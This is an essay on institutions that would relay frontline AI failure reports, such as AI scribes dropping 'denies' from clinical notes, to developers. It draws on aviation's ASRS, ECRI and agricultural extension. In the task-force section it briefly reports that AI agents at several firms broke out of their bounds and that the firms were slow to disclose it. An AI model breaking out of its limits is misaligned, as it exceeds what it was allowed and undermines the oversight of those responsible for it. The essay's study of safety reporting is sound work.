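# Institutions that connect domain operators with AI developers for safety evaluation

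## What these institutions are and what problem they address

A boundary organization works between two communities, involves people from both, and is accountable to both. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets out the idea for organizations that work between scientists and governments. A similar body could work between the organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in their daily work and the companies that build it. It would report the failures that people notice at work to the engineers who can correct them, then relay the engineers' response.

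A domain operator is an organization, such as a hospital, electricity utility or newsroom, that uses AI in its own field. A frontline practitioner is someone, such as a nurse, grid engineer or reporter, who does the operator's work and encounters the AI's failures directly. A developer is a company that trains a model or builds a product on one. A product may have two developers, one that trained the model and a vendor that built and sells the product.

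### A wrong word in a medical note

Many hospitals and clinics use ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Alberta Doctors' Digest's *Beware of silent mistakes of ambient scribes* (2025) describes an annual check-up at which a trainee doctor dictated "patient denies chest pain", the usual medical phrase for a patient who has none. The scribe wrote that the patient reports chest pain. Such an error can lead to unnecessary referrals. Errors can also spread from the note to other documents. In another of the article's examples, a scribe recorded a painful right knee as the left one, and the mistake passed into an X-ray request and then a surgical referral.

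AI scribes are known to drop negatives. *AI Scribe Risk Awareness* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of training slides for clinicians, lists "negation failure" as a separate error type. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a scribe in England dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and the patient heard that they had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis.

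Estimates of how often AI scribes fail vary widely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at a Californian health system rated 356 drafts from their own visits, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations and verified at least one failure, serious or not, in 31.3% of the 565 resulting notes. Doctors' own notes also contain errors, and Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) does not establish whether scribes make more or fewer.

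Suppose a nurse who was in the room reads the chest-pain note the next day, sees that it is wrong, and has the record corrected. This patient is safe, but the cause of the error is still in the software. To remove it, the nurse would have to reach someone who can change the software.

The nurse cannot see the model, and the fault may lie in the microphone, the speech recognition, the language model that condenses the transcript, or the instructions that one of several companies wrote for that model. *Position is Power* (2025) examines such standing instructions, or system prompts. Each organization in the chain can add its own, often without knowing what the others added, so an organization that notices biased output cannot tell whether its own prompt, an earlier one or the combination caused it. The same must be true of a missing "denies". Hospitals may not even know which version of the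 product they are using. Fox and colleagues could not get a version identifier for any of the three scribes. According to Togunwa and Platt's *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026), proprietary restrictions also limit what hospitals can learn about how often a scribe invents content and how accurate it is for different groups of patients.

The developer's engineers cannot see what happens on the ward. In the Californian pilot, the vendor measured how much of each draft physicians kept by counting the words they added, deleted or replaced. Correcting "reports" to "denies" counts as one replaced word, or a third of one percent of a 300-word note, the same as changing "painful" to "sore". A vendor that still had the recording could find the mistake by comparing it with the note, but someone would first have to pick that note out of thousands. The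 health system had less data than the vendor, because technical problems left it with note-level figures for only 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes.

The hospital, which bought the scribe, and the vendor, which may have built it on another company's model, stand between the nurse and the engineers. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organizations, from chip makers through model companies and application builders to the businesses that use the result. They warn that responsibility fragments when many organizations jointly produce and deploy a system. A report from the ward would have to pass through every organization in the chain, and each has some reason to hold it up. A hospital may worry about liability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) names commercial confidentiality as the most likely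 reason firms do not pass knowledge of risks down the chain to users, and confidentiality presumably also hampers reports going up the chain. The same work describes a harder case, in which the risk comes from the interaction of several firms' technologies and appears only in use. No firm could then find the fault by inspecting its own part.

In the meantime, the clinician is responsible for the note. *From Algorithm to Bedside* observes that clinicians still face legal liability that manufacturers often disclaim. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of what clinicians write about these tools, concludes that a clinician's signature serves more as a legal safeguard than as evidence of oversight. Signing makes a clinician responsible for a single note but doesn't assign anyone to look for patterns across notes. Healthwatch England, the statutory patient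 watchdog, has asked regulators for consistent guidance, including on which body people can contact about a problem with a scribe.

A feedback button inside the product would send complaints to the vendor more directly, but the vendor alone would decide which ones matter, and staff at other hospitals would learn nothing from them.

### Boundary work, boundary objects and standardized packages

Sociologists of science use the term "boundary work" for what people do to mark one domain off from another. Guston (2001) recounts in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* that the term was first used to explain how scientists defend their authority against fraud and pseudoscience. On this view, people draw the line between science and everything else in particular circumstances, often for strategic reasons, and no fixed essence separates the two. Sheila Jasanoff's research on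 scientific advisers and regulatory agencies then found that policy making can go better when the two sides blur the line between them than when they deliberately keep apart.

Errors by AI scribes can also lead each party to blame the other. Fitzgerald's slides divide these errors into gaps on the human side, which the doctor closes by speaking differently, and gaps on the AI side, which someone closes by changing how the system is prompted. When a scribe drops the word "denies", who has to act depends on which side the error is assigned to. The vendor has an interest in blaming unclear dictation and the hospital in blaming a defective product, and both explanations may be partly right.

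Guston worries that blurring the line between science and politics could politicize science, and equally that it could lead people in politics to copy the manner of science without reflection. Scholars therefore looked for things that could link two domains and keep the relation between them stable.

One candidate is the boundary object, a concept that Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced in 1989. Each side uses the object for its own purposes, and both keep their separate identities. Guston and colleagues give the example of a patent, which a scientist can use to establish priority or make money, and a politician can use to measure whether public research is productive. In the scribe's case, the object might be a short transcript with names removed and the correct note attached. The nurse can show it to the hospital's safety committee as evidence, and the engineer can run it through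 the software.

Such an object requires some agreement about what a good example looks like, and there may be none at the start. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), which applies these concepts to AI regulation, recommends looser "negotiating artifacts" when there is no shared structure. A rough draft that a nurse and an engineer mark up together would be one.

A standardized package is more robust than a boundary object because it changes what people do on both sides. Guston and colleagues cite model agreements for joint research between government scientists and private firms, which can make cooperation more frequent. An equivalent for scribes might be a standard contract clause requiring vendors to disclose the product version and reply to reports, and hospitals to record that version with every error they log. Judging by what Fox and colleagues encountered, vendors would have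 to change their habits, and hospitals most likely would too.

Objects and packages work only as long as both sides consent to use them, and a vendor that finds its replies embarrassing can stop replying. They also leave open how much blurring is useful and how much is harmful. Guston proposes having an organization handle these problems.

### Three criteria and two masters

To count as a boundary organization in Guston's sense, a body must meet three criteria:

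1. It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages.
2. It involves participants from both sides of the boundary, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
3. It exists at the frontier between two social worlds and has a distinct line of accountability to each.

The demand for two lines of accountability draws on principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. The agent usually knows more than the principal and can act unobserved, which creates two problems. The principal cannot tell good agents from bad ones when choosing (hidden information, or adverse selection), and cannot see what the agent does once it has the job (hidden behaviour, or moral hazard). The standard remedies are incentives and monitoring. A hospital that buys a scribe has both problems. It cannot observe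 the products' true error rates when choosing, and after signing it may not notice that the vendor has replaced the underlying model.

A boundary organization is an agent too, but it has two principals with opposed interests. Guston argues that this makes it steadier. A body between hospitals and scribe vendors would be tempted to soften an awkward finding to keep a vendor's cooperation, or to exaggerate one to please the hospitals. Neither principal could easily catch this alone, but each has a motive to watch for favours to the other. The body also needs resources from both, so if it strongly favoured one, it would lose resources it needs from the other.

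Guston and colleagues illustrate the logic with the Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed technical questions for the US Congress. Democrats and Republicans both sat on its governing board and read its work, and scholars have credited its reputation for neutrality to the need to answer to both parties. A new Republican Congress nonetheless abolished the office in 1995 by ending its funding, mainly for the sake of fiscal discipline.

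Guston and colleagues count a boundary organization as successful when it satisfies both sets of principals and stays stable, but that is not enough for safety. A hospital and a vendor could both be content with a body that files tidy reports and causes no trouble, while AI scribes kept dropping negatives from clinical notes. Stability is probably necessary, but a safety institution also needs a measure of success based on the failures themselves.

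### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Even a well-designed institution can produce findings that nobody uses. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, asked why decision makers so often ignore sound research, and identified three attributes that information needs. Salience is the information's relevance to the user's choices, including whether it arrives at the right time. Credibility is whether the user believes it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Legitimacy is whether the user regards the process behind it as unbiased, fair, and attentive to the values and concerns of the people involved.

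All three are judgements made by particular audiences, so one group can accept a finding that another rejects. An engineer may believe a scribe error is real after reproducing it, while a nurse may believe it because a colleague on a similar ward saw it happen. Practitioners also disagree among themselves. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of those who used scribes found errors in 10–30% of the documentation, yet about half of the users rated the errors insignificant or minor.

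Cash and colleagues argue that information is likely to have no effect if it falls below the threshold for any one attribute, however well it does on the other two. Their example of missing salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. Its intended readers, the governments party to the biodiversity convention, largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions its scientists chose to ask.

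Clearing all three thresholds is hard because a step that raises one attribute can lower another. The audit by Fox and colleagues shows this for scribes. They used AI models to review candidate errors and varied only the reviewing model's instruction. Under a strict instruction to refute a candidate wherever it defensibly could, the model upheld 9.3% of a sample of candidates. Under a lenient instruction, it upheld 79.0% of the same sample. A boundary organization that published only what survives strict review would gain credibility with a vendor's engineers, who would find little to dispute, but it would also discard errors that clinicians care about. A physician co-author blindly reviewed nine candidates that the strict reviewers had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine to be genuine failures. A nurse whose report was discarded this way would reasonably conclude that the exercise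 was not about the nurse's work.

If nurses choose every case instead, the findings will be more salient because they will concern what matters on the ward. But the vendor can then object that people with a grievance picked the worst notes they could find, which makes the findings less credible. Letting the vendor comment on drafts may answer that objection and make the process seem fairer to the vendor, though nurses may come to suspect a deal.

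Some measures raise several attributes at once. Healthwatch England collected accounts from patients who had spotted errors that a health professional missed. Including patients on the panel that reviews scribe errors would therefore make its findings more complete, which helps credibility, and give a voice to the people the errors harm, which helps legitimacy. Cash and colleagues also found such measures in their cases. They based their account on earlier literature, workshops with practitioners, and comparative case studies in water management, climate forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries, and they acknowledge that they have no formula for balancing the attributes. Their three attributes are better suited to diagnosing why a finding had no effect than to predicting which design will succeed.

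### How such a body differs from panels, evaluators and regulators

Other bodies already do parts of this job. A developer can recruit nurses and doctors to its own expert panel, which has the advantage of seeing confidential material and speaking directly to the engineers. But however frank its members are, the panel answers only to the developer, which appoints them, chooses the questions and can dissolve the panel. Hospitals have no comparable power over it.

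A technical evaluator measures how a system performs. Fox and colleagues, for example, evaluated no product of their own and released every prompt and verdict so that others could repeat the audit. Evaluators outside the developer have to work from the product's output because, as *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* points out, its development is proprietary. The larger difference between a technical evaluator and a boundary organization is in their relationships with hospitals and vendors. No hospital set the audit's questions, and no vendor had committed to responding to the findings. A boundary organization might well commission such an audit, and would then have to keep talking with hospitals and vendors after publication.

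A regulator answers to the government or legislature that gave it its legal powers, and it can compel compliance, whereas a boundary organization has to rely on persuasion. But a regulator can act only within its remit. Stanciuc reported that 27 different scribes were in use in the health service in England at the end of August 2026, and that the UK medicines and devices regulator had not classified them as medical devices, which left them outside its testing regime. This may change, as a national commission was due to advise the regulator on AI. Togunwa and Platt describe the classification of such tools in the United States as unclear.

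Another variant is the private regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments license private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from liability for harm that others cause by misusing their models. The certifiers would answer to the government that licenses them and, commercially, to the developers, who could choose among competing certifiers. Domain operators such as nurses and hospitals would have no formal role in the scheme.

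### A theory from science policy

Guston, Cash and their colleagues wrote about scientists and public decision makers, so whether their ideas apply to AI companies needs testing. Guston and colleagues only hypothesize that boundary organizations help useful knowledge move between science and policy, and they call their workshop a "plausibility probe" rather than a formal test. Their five cases include US agricultural extension, which links farmers with researchers, and the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund jointly. The institute is the closer precedent for AI because the car industry has money at stake in its findings.

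The analogy could fail for AI for several reasons. Scientists generally want to publish what they know, whereas a developer may treat the same kind of knowledge as a trade secret. The scribe involves a chain of at least four parties, so there is more than one boundary to manage. The arrangement depends on the nurse's knowledge, but strictly speaking the principal is the hospital, which may prefer to keep some errors quiet if it fears lawsuits. Software also changes faster than the aquifer and the fisheries that Cash and colleagues studied. Fox and colleagues, for example, had to work with notes from June and August 2026 without knowing whether the products had changed in between. A fair test would compare how soon the faults that practitioners report disappear from later versions with and without such a body.

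## Collecting failure reports from the people who use AI at work

A failure report is a practitioner's account of an AI error or a near miss, meaning an error that someone caught or that did no harm by luck. A boundary organization needs these reports before it can take anything to a developer, but most failures probably never get reported. A frontline practitioner has to notice the error, recognise that AI was involved and decide to report it. Staff at the receiving body then have to sort the report, investigate it and reply. Reports, or details that an engineer would need, are lost at every step.

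### From noticing an error to hearing back

People often miss errors even when checking is their job. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, describes simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it. Ratwani attributes this to humans being generally bad at tasks that require vigilance. The figure may not apply to scribes, since a physician checking a note has just seen the patient.

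Some failures produce nothing that a user could notice. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), gives the example of algorithms that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Models trained on skewed data may underestimate the risk in non-white patients and so raise fewer alerts for them. A nurse would not know that an alert was missing, and the pattern shows up only across many patients. Patients and their families have traditionally been among the first to notice harm in hospitals, but they cannot see most of the AI used in their care.

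Clinicians who notice an error may not blame the AI tool that caused it. A surgeon who receives a referral for the wrong knee, for example, will probably suspect that a colleague was careless before suspecting the colleague's AI scribe. Joyce and colleagues add that staff do not always know which AI tools are part of their workflow, and that frequent software updates can change the risks. At a Duke event covered by Healthcare Innovation, Nicoleta Economou, who runs AI governance at Duke's hospitals, said that many settings have no consistent way to link a safety event to a specific AI system.

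Duke has added an AI flag to the form its staff already use to report safety events. When someone ticks it, a clinician who understands AI, a monitor from the governance team and the people accountable for the tool join the usual review. Complaints that are not about safety, such as a tool being awkward to use, go through a separate channel. MedStar has a similar mechanism, which Ratwani calls "a weak solution" because it depends on the reporter suspecting AI. Joyce and colleagues also recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in a hospital. For each report, a reviewer could use the inventory to check which tools were in use, even if the reporter had not suspected AI.

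People may also decide not to report a failure they have noticed. A nurse who has corrected a note may consider the matter closed, and a clinician who signed the note would be reporting their own oversight as well as the software's error. Aviation had a similar problem in 1966, when Bobbie Allen, a US air safety official, said that fear of litigation, regulation and punishment was keeping information about incidents from the government. Near misses are especially easy to leave unreported because no patient was injured. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to record more of them, since they often outnumber harmful events and expose the same weaknesses. They suggest a thumbs-down button as an easy way to give early warning. The investigator would still have to work out what was wrong.

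At triage, staff choose which reports to pursue. A single report of an omitted "denies" that somebody corrected in time looks trivial, but it may take a dozen similar reports to reveal a fault in the product. A receiving body that discards minor reports will miss some serious faults. Duke's dashboards avoid this by counting issues by tool, severity and location, including errors that did no harm.

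Investigators then need to know what input the software received, which version was running and what instructions it had. A typical report contains only the faulty output, and the version may have changed by the time anyone looks. Hospitals have the most leverage to get this information before they buy the software. Joyce and colleagues advise them to require vendors to announce version changes that may affect safety, and to agree in advance on a process for reporting and resolving concerns.

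The last step is to reply to the person who filed the report. The receiving body can easily neglect this because it already has the information it wanted, but someone who hears nothing back has little reason to spend ten minutes on another report. A reply can also tell them something useful, such as that the mistake came from the microphone and that moving it would help.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

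US aviation has fifty years of experience with this problem. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators found that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. A hospital that discovers its AI scribe drops negatives is in much the same position today.

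The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It then had NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, receive and analyse the reports. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA's involvement would ensure anonymity and so increase the flow of information. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. The FAA funds it, NASA runs it, and a committee drawn from the aviation community advises on it.

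Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics or anyone else can file a report. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff includes experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
2. If a report describes a hazard, the analysts can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organization with the authority to correct it.
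3. They combine reports of the same event and select some for detailed analysis. They may telephone the reporter to clarify a point.
4. They return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, destroy the original report and add the anonymous record to a public database.

Once the identification strip has gone back to the reporter, nobody can ask them another question. This works for a report about a confusing runway sign, because an inspector can go and look at the sign. It would work less well for AI, because an engineer might need the exact recording a month later. A scheme for AI would have to save the product version and the time of use before discarding the name, but on a small ward the time alone might identify the nurse.

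Confidentiality has two exceptions. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, both with names attached. The FAA may not use any other report in enforcement. The FAA says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller or an inspector, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

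- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no evidence that the person is unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Whether a violation was "inadvertent" can be disputed. In the Fifth Circuit case *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a pilot challenged a 60-day suspension. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the pilot had flown in airspace for which the aircraft no longer had authorization, and had filed a report on time. Two tribunals refused the waiver, reasoning that the violation was not inadvertent because the pilot should have checked the authorization. The appeals court reversed and lifted the suspension, so the pilot received the protection only after litigation.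 A clinician who missed a scribe's error could face the same argument, that they should have checked.

The FAA can make this offer because it controls the penalty that pilots fear. A nurse may fear an employer, a licensing board and a patient's lawyer, and no single body can promise immunity from all three.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026, NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. Reports that trigger no alert still supply material for research and for a monthly newsletter that gets more than 1.5 million reads a year, so pilots learn from each other's mistakes even when no authority acts.

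In its briefing, NASA describes three alerts from 2023 that led to a response. Los Angeles airport committed to enlarging and moving a painted X that crews could miss in bad weather. The FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged a correction. Charlotte's airport traced wrong taxi instructions to a ramp controller and began working with its controllers on accuracy. NASA chose these examples, so they can't be used to estimate what share of alerts had any result. According to the same briefing, ASRS has no authority to correct problems and has to act through others.

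NASA also credits the system with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts crews to essential duties at critical stages of flight, and with a part in the origins of collision-avoidance equipment. Other people and events also contributed to those changes, so the system's effect is hard to isolate. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable", but a body that collects AI failures could measure the share of its alerts that end in a documented change and publish that figure from the start.

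### ECRI's reporting network for medical AI

Health care has a similar but smaller system. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, has run its Problem Reporting Network for medical devices since 1972, and in August 2026 it extended the network to AI. The service is free and confidential. Clinicians and hospitals can report errors that reached a patient as well as errors that someone caught first.

ECRI's clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate every submission, then tell the submitter what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report that describes the problem and recommends action. It informs manufacturers, health care providers and regulators. ECRI also draws on the reports for its annual public list of the main hazards in health technology.

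This gives the nurse with the chest-pain note a way around the chain of organizations between the ward and the engineers. A body with technical staff would tell the vendor about the fault, and other hospitals could learn of it too. The network may be especially useful for scribes because, as Joyce and colleagues explain, many documentation tools fall outside the authority of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States. ECRI gives each reporter a fuller answer than ASRS does, but as a private body it cannot waive penalties. It also cannot make a vendor disclose a prompt or a version history, so some investigations will end in an educated guess.

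ECRI supported its call for more reports by publishing a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

The 31% is a share of respondents, not an error rate. A respondent who saw one bad output counts the same as one who saw a hundred, and nobody recorded the number of correct outputs. Safety leaders also learn about most errors second-hand, so their answers depend on the same incomplete reporting that the network is meant to improve. Even a random sample of 124 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and ECRI does not describe how it found its respondents. People who had seen an error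 may have been more likely to respond. The survey also cannot rank products. Ambient scribes were the AI tools that respondents encountered most often, at 37%, which may only reflect how widely hospitals use them.

The 35% who were unsure may be the most informative result, because they work in patient safety and still could not tell whether they had encountered an AI error during the year.

### How many failures lie behind each report

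Suppose a hospital receives 25 reports of AI errors in a year. Suppose also that staff recognise 40% of all failures as AI-related and report 10% of those. Reports then represent 4% of failures, and the total is

25 ÷ (0.40 × 0.10) = 625 failures.

The percentages are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them. The table shows how many failures 25 reports would imply under other assumptions.

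| Share of failures recognised as AI-related | 5% of those reported | 10% of those reported | 25% of those reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,500 | 1,250 | 500 |
| 40% | 1,250 | 625 | 250 |
| 80% | 625 | 313 | 125 |

None of these assumptions is far-fetched, yet the highest total is twenty times the lowest. The 40% must also account for failures that nobody notices. If staff notice only a quarter of failures, as the physicians did in the simulations Ratwani described, and trace 40% of those to AI, the estimate rises from 625 to 2,500. If investigators find that five of the 25 reports were human mistakes, the original estimate falls to 500.

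A single percentage for all failures is a simplification. Staff are more likely to spot an invented diagnosis than a missing "denies", so their reports will overrepresent conspicuous errors. A developer that set its priorities by counting reports would work on the wrong faults first.

A rate also needs a count of uses. If the scribe wrote 10,000 notes that year, 625 failures would mean that 6.25% of notes were faulty, assuming one failure per note. If it wrote 500,000, the rate would be 0.125%. Without this count, a hospital that uses a scribe for every visit will look worse than one that hardly uses it. Aviation reports to ASRS fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but NASA (2021) attributes the drop to reduced flying during the pandemic, so it is not evidence that flying became safer.

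An increase in reports is just as ambiguous. When reports surged in 2023, NASA called the rise a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. If a hospital's campaign raised the share of recognised failures that staff report from 10% to 20%, its reports would double with no change in the software. Ranking hospitals or vendors by the number of reports would therefore penalise the ones that encourage reporting.

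Verified reports provide a minimum count of failures. Between 1988 and 1994, ASRS received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude, so at least that many overshoots happened. That may be all a regulator needs to know to decide whether the problem deserves attention. Reports are also good at revealing kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for.

Estimating a failure rate requires a method that does not depend on complaints. Auditors can check a sample of notes, as Fox and colleagues did with commercial scribes. Hospitals can also send data automatically to a registry. Joyce and colleagues describe one at the American College of Radiology that collects outcome data on certain AI tools from participating organizations, gives each organization its own results and tracks trends across all of them. Such a registry can reveal a decline in performance that no single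 hospital has enough cases to detect. It covers only the outcomes someone chose to record, so it would complement staff reports rather than replace them.

### Legal protection for organizations that report

ASRS protects individuals, but organizations have their own reasons not to report failures. An electricity utility that discloses an AI-driven attack might face a lawsuit or an investigation. A hospital that reports a scribe's error creates a document that a patient's lawyer could use against it. Joyce and colleagues ask policymakers to consider safe harbours, meaning legal protection for those who share information about AI safety events. A law could instead require operators to notify developers, but this would do little about errors that an operator can plausibly claim not to have noticed.

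The United States already has a safe harbour for cybersecurity under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that the public cannot obtain this information through freedom of information requests, and that regulators cannot use it against the company that shared it.

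The law covers threats and defences against them. A grid operator could use it to share evidence of an AI-driven intrusion, but a model that badly misjudged tomorrow's demand for electricity would not obviously qualify. The law is also an imperfect fit for attacks. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Experts told the office that uncertainty over liability is a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. They were also concerned that AI-specific threats are difficult to report because the law predates generative AI.

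The law that provides this protection is due to expire on December 11, 2026, and Congress has already let it lapse twice, for six weeks in October and November 2025 and for three days early in 2026. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups want a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. Only the House version includes one. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, will support a long renewal only if it also limits government pressure on social media companies, which has little to do with sharing threat data.

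The lapses offer a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much without a long-term law, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because companies with established habits and trusted contacts need a statute less. Nearly every hospital and utility would be new to reporting AI failures, so the lack of clear protection could do more damage to that reporting than it has to sharing in cybersecurity.

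The White House is facing the same problem with infrastructure operators. In October 2026 President Trump announced a task force on AI's security risks. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that it will coordinate the government's dealings with those operators, AI firms and civil society groups. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that on November 12 its members discussed how operators could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, as well as national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Several AI firms had taken weeks or months to disclose breakouts by their own AI agents, in some cases doing so only after independent researchers had found them.

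The task force has so far discussed options but adopted no new protection. Experts interviewed in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that the task force could struggle to work with operators because it does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal agency that specialises in protecting such systems.

Its structure may also make operators wary. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) lists three subcommittees, on coordination with operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. The FAA sent its reports to NASA to keep them away from the people who enforce the rules, but the task force puts reporting and law enforcement under one chair. The law enforcement group may only want to catch hackers, but an operator deciding whether to disclose a breach cannot rely on that until a written rule specifies,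 as the FAA's does, who will see the report and which penalties it cannot lead to.

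## Staff who work between users and researchers: agricultural extension

A reporting system collects only what people decide to write down. Agricultural extension, which employs staff to carry knowledge between researchers and farmers, partly avoids this problem because extension workers visit farms and can notice things that a farmer would not think to report. The United States has run such a service since 1914.

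### The county agent

In the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, David Cash of Harvard University traces agricultural extension to three laws. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave each state federal land to sell to found colleges of agriculture and mechanical arts, the "land-grant colleges". The colleges had little organized research to base their teaching on, so in 1887 Congress funded agricultural experiment stations in the states and told them to take account of local conditions and needs. Twenty-seven years later, the Smith-Lever Act of 1914 created a national service to connect this research with farms and reach people who were not enrolled as students. This was the Cooperative Extension Service, a joint effort of the US Department of Agriculture and the colleges. According to NCHEMS's *Extension as a Transformative Intermediary in Rural Development*, extension is now present in all of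 the more than 3,000 US counties.

The connecting falls to the county agent, also called a county educator. Cash describes three parts of the job:

- **Translating research.** The agent turns a college's general findings into practical guidance for a particular place. A result about how much water maize needs might become advice on when a farmer with sandy soil should run the pump.
- **Running trials on farms.** The agent manages demonstrations and field experiments in which farmers take part. Farmers can see whether a method works on land like theirs, and researchers can see whether their result holds outside the experiment station.
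- **Carrying problems back.** The agent brings farmers and scientists together so that farmers' needs influence what the scientists study.

An agent serving a group of hospitals could do similar work with AI scribes. The agent might show nurses which phrases a scribe tends to get wrong, run a new version alongside the old one on a single ward, and explain to the vendor why leaving out the word "denies" matters more than clumsy formatting.

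Both farmers and scientists influence the county agent. A committee elected in the county helps the agent set priorities, decide what to raise with scientists and make contacts among farmers. It can also recommend that the college hire or fire the agent, but it depends on the college to act. Because the college is the employer, the agent has to satisfy its scientists too. *Scale and cross-scale dynamics* (Cash, Adger and colleagues, 2004) instead describes a locally elected board that hires the agent itself, which gives farmers more power. Practice may have varied from place to place.

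Who sits on the committee would matter just as much for AI. Hospital managers bought the AI scribe and may not want to hear that it fails, so frontline practitioners would need their own seats. Elections would not guarantee balance, because a well-organized group can dominate them. In many counties, extension became closely tied to the Farm Bureau, a farmers' lobby.

### Cash's study of the High Plains aquifer

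Cash tested the idea of extension as a boundary organization on the management of the High Plains aquifer, a problem that no farmer or agency could solve alone. The aquifer lies beneath parts of eight states, in a region with fertile soil and unreliable rain. The area irrigated with groundwater grew almost sevenfold between 1949 and 1990, while rain refilled the aquifer slowly. Pumping in Nebraska can leave less water for the farm next door, though it does not lower the water in Texas. Managing the aquifer therefore requires knowledge of both the whole system and particular wells.

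Cash interviewed more than 80 people, including scientists, water managers, extension agents and farmers, and surveyed 220 county agents. He combined their answers with documents and with data on hydrology and irrigation. The study drew on nine counties in Nebraska, Kansas and Texas.

The main boundary objects Cash found were models of crops, groundwater and farm economics. Farmers supplied realistic inputs and said which outputs they could use, while scientists supplied technical skill and an understanding of the underlying processes. Cash concludes that neither group alone could have produced a model that was both relevant and scientifically sound. The two groups could use the same model for different purposes. A farmer might use a projection of well levels to choose next year's crop, and a hydrologist might use it to check a theory of how the aquifer refills.

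Agents also kept the cooperation within limits. Cash and colleagues (2004) explain that agents and water managers helped farmers influence what the models covered, while scientists kept control of the research and had their peers review it. In Texas, by contrast, collaboration did not extend to modellers from state agencies, and Cash and colleagues count Texas among the cases that had particular difficulty producing relevant information.

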